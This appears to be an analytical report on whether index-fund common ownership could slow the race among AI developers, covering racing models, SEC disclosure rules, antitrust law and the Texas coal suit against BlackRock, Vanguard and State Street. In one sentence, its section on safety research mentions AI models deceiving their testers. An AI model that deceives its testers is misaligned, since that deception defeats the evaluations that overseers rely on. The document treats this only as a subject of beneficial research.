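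For AI, this suggests that the Big Three have less reason to want developers to hold back than an investor that owned only AI developers would. The Big Three also own shares in the banks, shops and manufacturers that hope to use AI, and those companies gain when developers compete to make it better and cheaper.

### How would owners' interests reach managers?

Funds could influence competition in several ways, from asking rival companies to raise prices to not pressing them to compete. Hemphill and Kahan (2020) examined the possible mechanisms in *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership* and concluded that most are implausible or have little evidence behind them. They found selective omission the most plausible: a fund presses a company to make changes that help both the company and the rest of the fund's portfolio, and says nothing about changes that would help the company at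 a rival's expense.

Selective omission would be hard to prove, because the evidence is something a fund didn't do. It also carries much less antitrust risk than asking several developers to slow down. But a fund's silence slows a company only if its managers need a push to compete, and AI executives don't seem to need one. Even if BlackRock never urges Microsoft to outspend Amazon, Microsoft's managers may try to outspend it anyway.

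Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023) found a mechanism that works through executives' pay and doesn't require managers to know who owns their rivals. An executive whose wealth rises steeply with the share price has a strong reason to cut costs and win customers. Shareholders with stakes in rivals have less reason to insist on such pay. Antón and colleagues found that executives' wealth depended less on performance at companies with more common ownership, and that those companies were less productive. Lower productivity raises costs, which leads to higher prices. This mechanism only requires owners to be passive, which is how critics describe the Big Three.

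The people who run AI companies mostly have the opposite kind of pay. Founders such as Zuckerberg and Musk have much of their wealth in their own companies' shares, and Musk can earn many more shares by meeting SpaceX's targets. The Big Three could vote against generous stock plans that reward speed, but that would be an active choice, unlike the mechanism in the study.

ICI, the American fund industry's trade association, argues that funds have little to gain from weaker competition. Even if every airline raised fares by 4% and lost no customers, a fund tracking the S&P 500 would earn only slightly more. This argument is weaker for AI, since the five large AI companies are among the biggest in the index. It still holds for fund managers, who keep only a tiny share of any gain.

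### Does common ownership reduce research?

An AI race is mainly a contest in research and computing power, so studies of innovation are more relevant than studies of airline fares. Common ownership has two opposite effects on research. It discourages companies from developing new products that would take customers from rivals their shareholders also own. But rivals also learn from one another's discoveries, which gives common owners a reason to support research that a company concerned only with its own profits wouldn't have.

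López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, worked out which effect wins in a model where companies do research to cut their costs. The answer depends on how much of the benefit spills over to rivals:

- When little spills over, more common ownership means less research and less output.
- At intermediate levels, companies do more research but still produce less, because they also compete less for customers.
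- When most of the benefit spills over, both research and output increase.

Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz tested a similar idea in *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?*, using measures of how closely companies' technologies and products overlap. Common ownership was associated with more innovation when companies had more to learn from each other than to lose to each other. The relationship became less favourable as competition for the same customers mattered more.

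AI developers fit both descriptions. Methods spread quickly as researchers publish and change employers, which suggests that common ownership could increase research. But developers also sell very similar products to the same customers, and a common owner might see several nearly identical training runs as a waste of money. Neither study covers advanced AI, so they don't show which effect is larger.

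The case is clearer for safety research. A better way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers would help every developer and take few customers from any of them, so a common owner should want companies to do more of this work and share it. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has shown that common ownership increases safety research. But the Big Three could request it without asking any company to give up revenue.

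### A race for one prize

Suppose instead that the developers are competing for a single prize, such as a lasting lead in the most capable AI. Korinek and Vipra cite projections by banks and consultancies that the technology could underpin 7% to 10% of world output within a decade, and conclude that it makes sense for companies to race to become the incumbent.

None of the common ownership studies described so far covers an AI race. The calculation below combines their profit weight with a simple contest, so its result is an inference.

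The winner gets a prize worth V, and one company will certainly win. Extra spending raises a company's chance of winning by δ, which is worth δ × V to it. The rivals' chances fall by δ in total, so a company that places a weight κ on their profits subtracts κ × δ × V:

gain from racing harder = δ × V × (1 − κ)

If the prize is worth $1 trillion, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to a company that considers only its own profits. With κ = 0.7, it is worth $3 billion, so the company has 30% of the usual incentive to race.

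That result assumes the company places the same weight κ on every rival. If it places that weight only on rivals that account for a fraction h of the lost chances, and no weight on the others, the gain is δ × V × (1 − h × κ). With h = 0.3 and κ = 0.7, the company keeps 79% of the incentive, and the extra point is worth $7.9 billion.

Developers can also gain speed by taking less care. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how this can become a race to the bottom. One company cuts safety spending to move ahead, and its rivals, now expected to finish behind it, cut theirs to catch up.

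Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modeled this dynamic in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the "enmity" between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 1, a team finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it values a rival's safe victory as much as its own.

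A company that values its rival's profit at κ times its own has an enmity of 1 − κ. The model doesn't include shareholders, but we can use this value to estimate how much common ownership would reduce the danger.

Take two companies that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by Δ. The chaser can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. By overtaking, it gets a win that is safe with a probability of at most s − Δ. By staying behind, it gets κ × s, its share of the leader's safe win. The chaser therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ ≤ κ × s, and the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is:

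s = Δ / (1 − κ), up to a maximum of 1

The table uses Δ = 0.2, a lead worth a fifth of the speed that a company would lose by being fully careful.

| Chaser's weight on the leader's profit (κ) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.8 or more | 1.00 | 0% |

The percentages are far too high to be forecasts, because every shortcut in the model risks total disaster. The more important result is that the danger falls little until the weights are high, and then it falls sharply. The weight that matters is the chaser's κ, because the leader can be careful only if the chaser is willing to lose. If Microsoft led the race and xAI were close behind, Microsoft's large weight on its rivals would not make the race any safer.

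*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests designing powerful AI so that several companies and governments can control one system together, which would reduce the pressure to be first. It warns that this may be hard under antitrust law. Index funds offer a much weaker kind of sharing, because each saver owns a little of every listed developer but controls none of them.

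In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three labs racing each other get through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months. The same period would take 69 months if one rule set every lab's research spending to maximise their combined payoff. The effect would be much the same if each lab gave the others' payoffs the same weight as its own (a weight of 1), so in this model common ownership could add at most roughly 51 months.

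A single lab that adopts the slower pace achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Common ownership would have the same problem if it affected only some labs. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes the point without a formal model, noting that each company can slow only its own pace.

### Do the AI companies fit the theory?

Common ownership could slow the race only if the leading developers and the companies closest behind them gave substantial weight to each other's profits, and most of them probably don't.

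When influence is measured by votes, Meta places close to zero weight on other companies' profits. Alphabet's average weight on other S&P 500 companies is still 0.30 in Khoo's 2017 data. Page and Brin owned only about 6% of Alphabet's shares in that data, so the formula gives them less importance than their 58% of the votes suggests. They could decide every vote without regard to the funds, and the weight would then be zero. Musk could do the same at SpaceX, as could Anthropic's co-founders on ordinary votes. Index funds own no OpenAI shares directly.

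That leaves Microsoft and Amazon with high weights. In the race, they mainly finance OpenAI and Anthropic and supply them with computing power, and neither is the developer that most others are trying to catch up with.

Economists sometimes call a competitor without common owners, such as the unlisted DeepSeek, a maverick, and mavericks lead the field in AI. In an eight-company model by Backus and colleagues, the rise in common ownership since 1980 more than tripled profits when it covered every company, but raised them by only about 70% when one company was a maverick.

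Some developers are tied together more directly, because they own parts of each other. Siegler, a technology writer, made these estimates before Anthropic listed its shares:

| Investor | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20% | 6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13% | – |
| Nvidia | 2.6% | – |
| Microsoft | 1.3% | 23% |

A dash means the estimates quoted here give no figure. These stakes affect Alphabet's founders in a way that the Big Three's holdings can't. If Anthropic gains a dollar of value, Alphabet gains about 13 cents, whoever controls Alphabet's votes. That stake alone gives Alphabet a weight of about 0.13 on Anthropic. The stakes already matter to the companies' results. According to Wealth Professional's *AI's biggest profits now come from betting on itself*, more than 70% of Alphabet's net income in the second quarter of 2026 came from investments in other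 companies, chiefly SpaceX. Investment gains made up about 65% of Amazon's net income, largely because of Anthropic.

But a weight of 0.13 leaves Alphabet with 87% of its incentive to beat Anthropic, and Anthropic has no matching stake in Alphabet to make it hold back in return. Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic computing power, so they earn more when Anthropic grows faster.

Spending on AI shows no sign of restraint. The weights calculated from the Big Three's stakes imply that Microsoft would have only about 16% of the usual incentive to outdo Amazon, and Amazon about 28% of the usual incentive to outdo Microsoft. Yet both have raised their AI spending to record levels, as have Alphabet and Meta, where founders are in charge. The independent developers are also committing enormous sums. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic made agreements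 for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026.

Common ownership may still have had an effect, because the companies might have spent even more with different shareholders. A common owner could also approve of much of the spending. Microsoft and Amazon build data centres for OpenAI and Anthropic, their supposed rivals, and the rest of an index fund's portfolio may benefit from cheaper AI. High spending on data centres is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than a price war would be.

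Comparing Microsoft and Amazon with Alphabet and Meta doesn't solve the problem. The theory predicts that Alphabet and Meta would race harder because their founders control them, but the four also differ in their products, customers and cash, and four companies are too few to isolate the effect of founder control.

Changes in index membership might provide a better test, because they change a company's shareholders but not its business. Boller and Scott Morton (2019) found that when a company joined the S&P 500, its rivals' share prices moved in line with the profit weights. Anthropic and SpaceX could eventually provide similar tests, but probably weak ones, because their founders would keep control.

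## What does US law let these shareholders ask for?

US law allows one investor to own shares in rival companies but limits what the investor can do with them. BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street can tell an AI company that it worries about safety, ask how the board oversees the risks, and vote against the directors. A manager that threatened to vote against directors unless the company delayed a model would probably lose the right to file Schedule 13G, the short disclosure form that all three use. If the three jointly pressed several developers to train more slowly, they would risk an antitrust suit like the one that Texas and other states brought against them over coal.

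### The duty behind each vote

Since 2003 the SEC has required fund managers to adopt written voting policies designed to serve their clients' best interest. The client is the fund, so a manager can support a proposal only for a reason connected to the fund's investments, not just because its staff are afraid of AI.

One such reason is that a company that skips safety tests exposes its shareholders to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. A vote that cost Microsoft money to protect the fund's other holdings would be harder to defend. The rule doesn't forbid that argument, but the manager owes its duty to each fund separately, and a vote that helped a broad fund could hurt a technology fund. A reason based on the company's own value is the easiest to defend for every fund.

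### Schedule 13D or Schedule 13G

A holder above 5% that can't use Schedule 13G must file the longer Schedule 13D within five business days. It must disclose its recent trades and its plans for the company, and report material changes within two business days. Buying or selling 1% of the company counts as a material change. Schedule 13G requires much less information, and a fund manager has until 45 days after the end of the quarter to file it. To use it, the manager must certify that it doesn't hold the shares to change or influence control of the company.

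The SEC judges 13G eligibility company by company, so losing it at Microsoft wouldn't affect a manager's filings on Amazon. But each of the Big Three applies one voting policy to thousands of companies. If a manager enforced an AI policy in a way that disqualified it at one company, it would also be disqualified wherever else it did the same.

On 11 February 2025 the SEC's staff published a new answer to the question of when talking to a company disqualifies a 13G filer. Dunshee (2025), in *New CDI Jeopardizes 13G Eligibility for Investors “Influencing” Through Director Votes*, reproduced it in full. The staff placed conduct on a scale:

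- A manager can't use the form if it specifically calls for the sale of the company or much of its assets, a restructuring, or the election of directors other than the company's own candidates.
- A manager may generally discuss its views and how they could affect its votes, if it does no more than that.
- A manager that "exerts pressure on management to implement specific measures" may be influencing control, and so may lose the form.

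The staff gave two examples of pressure. In one, the manager recommends a change, such as a new pay plan or specific action on a social, environmental or political policy, and states or implies that its support for directors depends on that change. In the other, the manager tells the company that it falls short of the manager's voting policy and states or implies that it will oppose directors unless the company changes.

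According to White & Case's *Under Pressure* (2025), managers had relied on an older answer under which discussions of governance, pay and social issues were generally compatible with the short form. The new answer came out at the busiest time of the voting season, and Cooley (2025) called the response swift and widespread. BlackRock and Vanguard suspended their meetings with companies, then soon resumed them more cautiously.

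Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G* (2025) predicted that companies would feel less pressure from large investors and receive less informative feedback. If a board can't find out in a meeting what a shareholder dislikes, it may not learn until the votes come in.

### "We will vote against your directors unless you delay this model"

A manager that said this to Microsoft would probably lose 13G status for its Microsoft shares, because it would be making its support for directors depend on a specific measure, as in the staff's first example. The manager could argue that delaying a model isn't a "social, environmental, or political policy", but the staff use that list only to illustrate a broader point about pressure.

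Small changes to the request would make a large difference. The table applies the February 2025 wording to different ways of raising the same concern.

| What the manager does | Likely effect on 13G status |
|---|---|
| Tells the company it thinks outsiders should test models before release | Keeps it |
| Explains that AI oversight can affect its votes on directors | Keeps it |
| Votes against the director responsible for AI risk without warning, then publishes its reason | Probably keeps it, because the examples concern pressure in discussions |
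| Tells the board that it falls short of the manager's AI policy and hints at votes against directors | May lose it |
| Promises to oppose directors unless the company delays a model | Probably loses it |
| Calls for the company to sell its AI business, or for new directors from outside the company's list | Loses it |

State Street's 2017 campaign for women on boards would be riskier today. The firm could still put the rule in its published policy and vote accordingly, but privately warning a particular board before the vote would come close to the staff's second example.

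Dunshee noted that the guidance might force managers to choose between discussing the consequences of their policies and keeping the short form. Mark Uyeda, then the SEC's acting chairman, had already argued that an implied threat to vote against a director could amount to influencing control.

The guidance is only the staff's reading of the rule. The staff can change it without a commission vote, and they last updated the SEC (2017) page that collects such answers on 17 November 2026. A manager willing to file Schedule 13D at one company could also make the threat openly. None of the Big Three has shown any sign of wanting to do so, and doing it at hundreds of companies would cost much more.

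### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

The Big Three almost never file shareholder proposals, so they can vote on AI safety only if someone else puts it on the ballot. Under the SEC's rules, a shareholder can file with as little as $2,000 of stock held for three years. A company can leave out a proposal for certain reasons, such as that it concerns the ordinary running of the business. It would likely raise that objection to a request to delay a particular model.

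Companies that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal used to ask the SEC's staff whether they objected. On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop giving their views on nearly all such requests for the season ending in September 2026. Companies still had to give notice of an exclusion, but a shareholder who had filed the proposal and disagreed would have to sue instead of relying on the staff to object.

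Amazon succeeded in excluding all seven of the shareholder proposals it tried to exclude in 2026. If proposals had survived at the previous year's rate, its shareholders would have voted on about two more. The staff's withdrawal probably also explains part of the market-wide fall in environmental and social proposals that year, though fewer investors may have filed them.

The staff continued to review only whether state law allows a proposal at all. In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested that Delaware law may give shareholders no right to make advisory proposals. If Delaware's courts agreed, companies incorporated there could exclude nearly every kind of AI proposal that shareholders have filed.

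Poor results can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Under thresholds that the SEC adopted in 2020, a company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject for three years if its latest vote was below:

- 5%, after one vote in the past five years
- 15%, after two votes
- 25%, after three or more

Several of the AI proposals described earlier now fall below these thresholds. The data proposal fell short of 15% in 2026, its second year at both Alphabet and Meta, so both companies could leave it out in 2027. Alphabet could also leave out the climate, water and audit committee proposals. The Microsoft proposal on customers' misuse of AI cleared every threshold in 2025.

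Founders' votes make the thresholds much harder to reach. Alphabet's founders cast 52.9% of the votes, so if every share votes, a proposal needs 32% of the outside vote (15% / 47.1%) to reach the second threshold and 53% to reach the third. At Meta the figures are 38% and 64%. A proposal can therefore win a majority of Meta's outside vote three times and still be kept off the ballot. Opposition from the Big Three can decide whether a subject can return to the ballot.

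State law can add further limits. A 2025 Texas law lets certain companies incorporated there accept proposals only from shareholders who have held $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes for at least six months. These shareholders must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. SpaceX, a Texas company, adopted the ownership threshold before it listed.

Filers have also lost a cheap way to campaign. In January 2026 the SEC's staff stopped letting investors who own $5 million or less of a company's stock use the agency's public filing system to post letters urging others to vote.

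### The order on proxy advisers

On 11 December 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis, which have foreign owners and dominate the market. The order directed the SEC to review its rules on these firms and on shareholder proposals, especially where the rules concern diversity or environmental and social goals. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether the advisers engage in unfair methods of competition.

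The order could affect fund managers directly because it told the SEC to consider when managers that use the same adviser might form a "group" through that adviser. Investors form a group when they agree to act together on a company's shares, and the SEC then counts their holdings as one for the 5% test. The Big Three mostly follow their own policies, so they are less exposed than smaller managers that follow an adviser's recommendations.

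An order to review rules doesn't itself change them, but it may discourage an adviser from starting to recommend votes against directors who neglect AI safety. Both the board-diversity campaign and Engine No. 1 had support from advisers' voting recommendations.

### Two antitrust laws

Two federal laws restrict what shareholders can ask of competing companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Fund managers could break it only by agreeing with each other or with someone else, though the agreement can be unspoken.

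Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids anyone to acquire shares where the effect of buying them, or of using them by voting or otherwise, "may be substantially to lessen competition". A violation does not require an agreement. A lawful purchase can become unlawful years later if the owner uses the shares differently. The Supreme Court applied the section in 1957 to the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors.

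Section 7 exempts passive investors if they bought the shares solely for investment and do not use them to lessen competition or try to. The Big Three depend on this exemption because they own shares in nearly every listed rival of each company they invest in.

### Texas v. BlackRock

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the Big Three in a federal court in Texas, and two more states joined in January 2025. The states accused the three of using their shares in coal companies to cut coal output and raise prices, in breach of both acts. The three are among the largest shareholders of nine listed coal producers, and together owned between 25% and 34% of seven of them. The states' theory resembles the economists' argument about common ownership, except that the states alleged active pressure on the companies.

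The FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the states in May 2025. On 1 August the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), let nearly all the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling shows which alleged conduct would break the law, but not whether the managers engaged in it.

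The judge, Jeremy Kernodle, relied on a sequence of alleged acts, beginning with public commitments. All three firms joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in 2021, BlackRock and Vanguard on the same day and State Street a few weeks later. Members pledged to use their votes and meetings to bring the emissions of everything they managed to net zero by 2050. BlackRock and State Street had also joined Climate Action 100+, an investor campaign to get large emitters to cut their emissions.

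The firms then repeated those goals in public statements. After that, BlackRock and State Street voted against directors at coal companies whose climate disclosures they found inadequate, and Vanguard met the managers of at least four of the companies.

Finally, the states alleged harm. Between 2019 and 2022, the price of thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn, rose by 25.5% while the listed producers' output fell by 19.2%. In the second market the states defined, which covers part of Wyoming and Montana, prices rose by 21.2% and the listed companies cut output by 18.2%, while privately held producers increased theirs by 6.1%. The managers replied that the comparison should start in 2020, when the pandemic had already cut demand, because output rose after that. Kernodle left that dispute for later.

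The weakest part of the states' case was the alleged agreement. They had no direct evidence of one, and Kernodle described the question as "a close call". He allowed the claim because the managers had behaved alike and three other facts made an agreement plausible: a shared moral motive to fight climate change, a financial motive, and similar demands that the companies disclose sensitive information. He added that good intentions do not excuse an antitrust violation.

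Courts treat agreements among competitors to cut output as automatically illegal. Kernodle declined to treat the alleged agreement that way because it was among investors in another industry and was the first of its kind. The states will therefore have to show that it harmed competition or could have done so.

He also allowed a separate claim about disclosure. The managers had asked coal companies to disclose their emissions targets and the emissions that customers would cause by burning their coal. The states argued that each company could work out its rivals' future production from those figures.

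### What Vanguard agreed to

Vanguard settled with the states on 25 February 2026. It paid $29.5 million and admitted no wrongdoing, and the states gave up their claims against it. The payment roughly equals the extra fees Vanguard could expect over ten years, at its average 2017 fee, from raising the value of a $3 trillion company by 1%.

In the *Settlement Agreement* (2026), published by the Missouri Attorney General's Office, Vanguard also accepted "passivity commitments" that run for five years. They cover the US shares held by the American funds that Vanguard itself manages, which include its index funds. For those shares, Vanguard promised that it would:

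- not "direct or attempt to direct the business strategies or operations of portfolio companies"
- not nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals or solicit other shareholders' votes
- not sell shares, or threaten to, as a way of getting a company to act
- leave PRI, the UN-backed investor network, and stay out of any organisation that advocates "specific output or emissions targets or levels"
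- publish its votes at least four times a year

It must also expand voting choice, which lets a fund's investors choose the policy for their portion of the shares.

Vanguard now has to give each company a notice at or before the start of a meeting. In it, Vanguard states that its funds "have no intent to influence company strategy or operations", that its support for directors doesn't depend on anything it discusses, and that it can't talk about how it intends to vote. The last restriction is stricter than the SEC's guidance, which allows a manager to explain how its views may inform its votes.

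Vanguard can still talk to directors about governance, the board's oversight of the business, and SEC-required disclosure of material risks. But it agreed that the purpose of these talks would be to protect long-term value "at the particular company in question". That wording makes it difficult for Vanguard to argue that Microsoft should accept a loss for the sake of the fund's other holdings. Elsewhere, the agreement defines savers' interests as the best long-term returns "in each fund", which might allow that argument.

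*Vanguard Settlement in Coal Suit Reframes Investment Stewardship Debate*, in Today's General Counsel, argues that the commitments largely restate duties Vanguard already had, and that leaving the climate groups was its most substantive concession. This is fair on the duty to seek returns, but no law requires a shareholder to give up filing proposals or nominating directors. Vanguard wasn't using those rights, so it gave up little in the short run. But until at least early 2031, it can't start using them if it becomes convinced that an AI company is dangerous.

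Vanguard can still vote for proposals and board candidates that others put forward. Voting for better board oversight of AI would fit the agreement, but voting for a proposal to pause training would risk the states accusing Vanguard of trying to direct a company's operations. Vanguard had already stopped supporting environmental and social proposals by 2025, so the agreement probably affected its votes less than what it says to companies.

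BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the states' collusion suit. After Vanguard settled, State Street called the case "baseless and without merit," according to Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). The settlement requires Vanguard to give the states documents from up to eight agreed people and up to three depositions, which the states can use against the other two firms.

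### What remains for trial

BlackRock and State Street moved for partial judgment in March 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. They argued that the chain from their investments to household electricity bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*, May 2026).

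Jarvis (2026) reported on 2 November that the judge had narrowed the suit but let stand the claims that Iowa and Nebraska brought on behalf of their residents who buy electricity. A trial would have to determine whether the two managers agreed with each other and whether they caused the fall in coal output. The managers could still settle or persuade the judge to decide the case without a trial.

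The same question of who can sue ended a different case in September 2026, in which Michigan accused oil companies of conspiring to suppress renewable energy. A federal court dismissed the suit because the state couldn't show that the alleged conspiracy directly caused the higher energy prices it complained of, according to Mondaq's *Michigan's Novel Antitrust Climate Suit Against Energy Companies Dismissed*. Part of the difficulty was a 1977 Supreme Court rule that prevents indirect buyers from suing for damages under federal antitrust law.

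This defence would be weaker in a case about AI. A household buys electricity from a utility, which buys coal from a mine, but many businesses buy AI services directly from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. If those companies slowed down and raised prices under pressure from their shareholders, the harm to their customers would be much more direct than the harm to households in the coal case.

### How the coal reasoning would apply to AI

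Suppose the Big Three issued a joint letter after the incidents of summer 2026, asking Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to train new models more slowly, and then voted against directors at companies that refused. This would include most of what the Texas court found sufficient: a public commitment, a shared moral purpose, similar votes at about the same time, and a goal of less output. The states in the coal case had to infer an agreement, but the letter would be direct evidence of one.

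The three managers' stakes in Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are slightly smaller than the stakes they held in most of the coal companies, and slightly smaller than du Pont's stake in General Motors. But the court held that an investor needs only enough influence to harm competition, and it considered how dispersed the other shareholders were. Influence would be hard to prove at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders could ignore the letter.

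The managers would have a better answer on harm than in the coal case. Coal is a uniform product sold by the tonne, whereas a slower training run may delay a better product without reducing the AI that customers can buy today, so plaintiffs would have to argue that customers lost quality or innovation. OpenAI and other developers outside the funds' reach could also take business from any company that slowed down, which would limit the harm. But private coal producers increased their output too, and the states cited this to argue that the listed producers were holding back.

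#### Does a safety purpose help?

Fear of disaster wouldn't excuse an agreement to reduce competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court said that Congress had already chosen competition, and that the society couldn't defend its ban by claiming competition itself was unsafe.

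Safety can help the investors' legal position if it is part of what customers are buying. The Texas court distinguished the climate initiatives from an earlier case in which a trade association let manufacturers put its logo on products that met its quality standards. Manufacturers could still sell products without the logo, so competition continued. If investors supported a voluntary certificate for well-tested AI models, their position would be much closer to that case than to the coal case. If companies needed the certificate to keep their directors, it would be closer to the coal case.

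#### Is it safer to ask only for information?

Whether shareholders can ask for information depends on what it is. The court was most concerned with facts about future output, which competitors could use to limit output together. If shareholders demanded that every developer publish its planned computing power, training dates and release schedule, rivals could see each other's plans. People who want to verify a slowdown would need those same facts, so this limit matters more for AI than it first appears.

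Test results for models already on sale, and descriptions of who on the board sees them, reveal little about a company's future output. Results for unreleased models are a less clear case, because they can show rivals how close a company is to its next product.

#### Can one manager ask one company at a time?

A manager that acts independently avoids the Sherman Act. If all three managers published nearly identical AI policies in the same week, plaintiffs could begin to make the coal argument against them, and each manager would want records showing how it reached its decision on its own.

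The Clayton Act would still apply, because a single owner of several rivals can break Section 7 acting alone. If BlackRock privately asked Microsoft, then Amazon, then Alphabet to slow down, a court could treat the three requests as one use of its shares. A request to one company about a specific defect in a model would be far less likely to harm competition, since its rivals could carry on.

The requests with the least legal risk would therefore do the least to slow a race.

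A portfolio-wide argument also creates legal risk. A manager that defended its vote by saying that slower AI would protect its other holdings would give plaintiffs written evidence of a financial motive.

### A request that would probably be lawful

In the coal case, the federal government accepted that fund managers can engage in "typical asset manager behavior", such as discussing good governance and oversight with directors. One of the Big Three could write this to Microsoft with little risk: "A serious accident with an AI model could badly damage your company's value. Which directors receive the results of safety tests before a release, and can they stop it? We consider how boards oversee material risks when we vote." The letter concerns one company's value and a board process, and it doesn't promise a vote in exchange for a decision. Vanguard would have to leave out the letter's last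 sentence or make it very general.

The table compares requests under the three sets of limits. The entries are inferences from the SEC guidance, the coal ruling and the settlement, because no court has ruled on this kind of shareholder request about AI safety.

| Request | Schedule 13G | Antitrust risk | Vanguard's settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager asks a board how it oversees AI risk | Safe | Very low | Allowed |
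| One manager asks for test results on released models | Safe without a threat | Low | Allowed if the SEC requires the disclosure; otherwise doubtful |
| One manager opposes directors at boards with no oversight of AI risk | Probably safe without private warnings | Low | Probably allowed |
| One manager threatens directors unless a company delays a model | Probably lost | Low to moderate | Barred |
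| One manager asks several rivals to slow training | Lost if it applies pressure | High | Barred |
| All three ask several rivals to slow training | Probably lost, and they may count as a group | Very high | Barred |

Investors who want a general slowdown would first need the law to change. The coal defendants' supporters warned that accepting the states' theory would damage index funds and the capital markets. Judge Kernodle replied that an industry that needs an antitrust exemption must ask Congress for one.

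## Who should decide how index-fund shares are voted?

The Big Three cast about a quarter of the votes at Microsoft, and hardly any of the savers whose money bought the shares have told them how to vote. The managers have split their voting teams and begun to let savers choose a voting policy, but most savers who do so choose policies that usually side with company boards. Scholars and politicians have proposed going further, and their main reforms would prevent the Big Three from passing an AI proposal that other shareholders narrowly oppose.

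### The problem of twelve

John Coates, a Harvard law professor, argued in *The Problem of Twelve* (2018) that the growth of index funds would soon give about a dozen people practical power over most large US companies. He objected that nobody had elected them and that the public had no good way to hold them to account, though he did not accuse them of abusing their power.

Few people decide how BlackRock votes its index-fund shares. According to BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026), its index-fund team of just over 60 people, led by Amra Balic and John Roe, voted on more than 154,000 proposals at over 12,000 companies in the year to June 2026. Clients with more than three quarters of BlackRock's $8.9 trillion in listed shares leave their votes to this team.

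Defenders of index funds, such as Kahan and Rock, argue that when thousands of small investors own a company, none of them has enough votes to challenge its executives, so the executives answer to nobody. On this view, a few large shareholders are one of the few remaining checks on executives, and the greater danger is that they do too little.

If the heads of the Big Three's voting teams decided that AI was moving too fast and got Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia to slow down, Coates's objection would apply. A handful of fund managers would be setting the pace of a technology that affects everyone. The funds' defenders could reply that the executives who set the pace now are also unelected.

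If the same people voted against directors who had delayed a profitable model, Coates's objection would be just as strong, but the defenders' reply would fail, because the managers would be adding to the pressure on companies to hurry. Anyone who welcomes the managers' power only when it slows AI still needs a separate argument for why fund managers should decide.

The managers would also find it harder to slow AI than to speed it up. If they jointly asked companies to slow down, they would risk an antitrust suit like the one over coal, whereas a manager can help AI move faster by voting with executives who already want that. The Big Three side with executives on nearly every ballot, so they have influenced AI mainly by leaving the decisions to companies.

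### Two voting teams at each manager

*2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) reports that the 2026 proxy season was the first in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each had more than one voting team. All three writers work for Innisfree, a firm that companies hire to win shareholder votes. They attribute the splits to regulatory and political pressure, and note that a smaller team is less likely to control more than 5% of a company.

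BlackRock has one stewardship team for index funds and another for active funds. It reported on the two teams' work separately for 2025, and *The Big Three Shift Approach to Stewardship*, written before the 2026 season, describes the split as complete. Cooley's *Key Updates in BlackRock's and Vanguard's 2026 US Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026), however, dates the split to the 2026 season.

Vanguard split its fund management in two in January 2026, and each part has its own voting team. The larger team, at Vanguard Capital Management, votes the shares held by Vanguard's broad index funds and most of the foreign shares held by Vanguard funds. The team at Vanguard Portfolio Management votes the shares held by US funds that track one sector or one type of company, such as small or fast-growing ones, and by funds that pick shares by formula.

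Vanguard's shares in the AI companies are divided very unevenly between its two teams. According to Vanguard's year-end figures, the larger team has 85% of its Amazon shares and 82% of its voting Alphabet shares. At Microsoft the team has about 77%. Smaller companies make up more of the specialised funds, so the other team has 60% of the shares at ACI Worldwide, a payments software company. The larger team still holds about 7.5% of Microsoft, so the split hasn't taken Vanguard below the 5% threshold there.

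The new teams have mostly voted alike so far. Cooley found that BlackRock's and Vanguard's core policies were largely unchanged. Crozier and colleagues report that two teams at the same manager often vote the same way, but expect more disagreement as the teams develop their own policies.

### Voting choice

In January 2022 BlackRock began offering large institutions voting choice, which lets investors pick the voting policy for their portion of a fund's shares. It opened the programme to individuals in February 2024, starting with more than three million accounts in its S&P 500 fund. Vanguard began a similar programme in 2023, and State Street also has one.

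| | Vanguard, 2026 | BlackRock, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets whose investors may choose | About $4 trillion | $3.96 trillion |
| Assets whose investors have chosen | $151 billion | $923 billion |
| Chosen, as a share of eligible assets | 3.8% | 23% |

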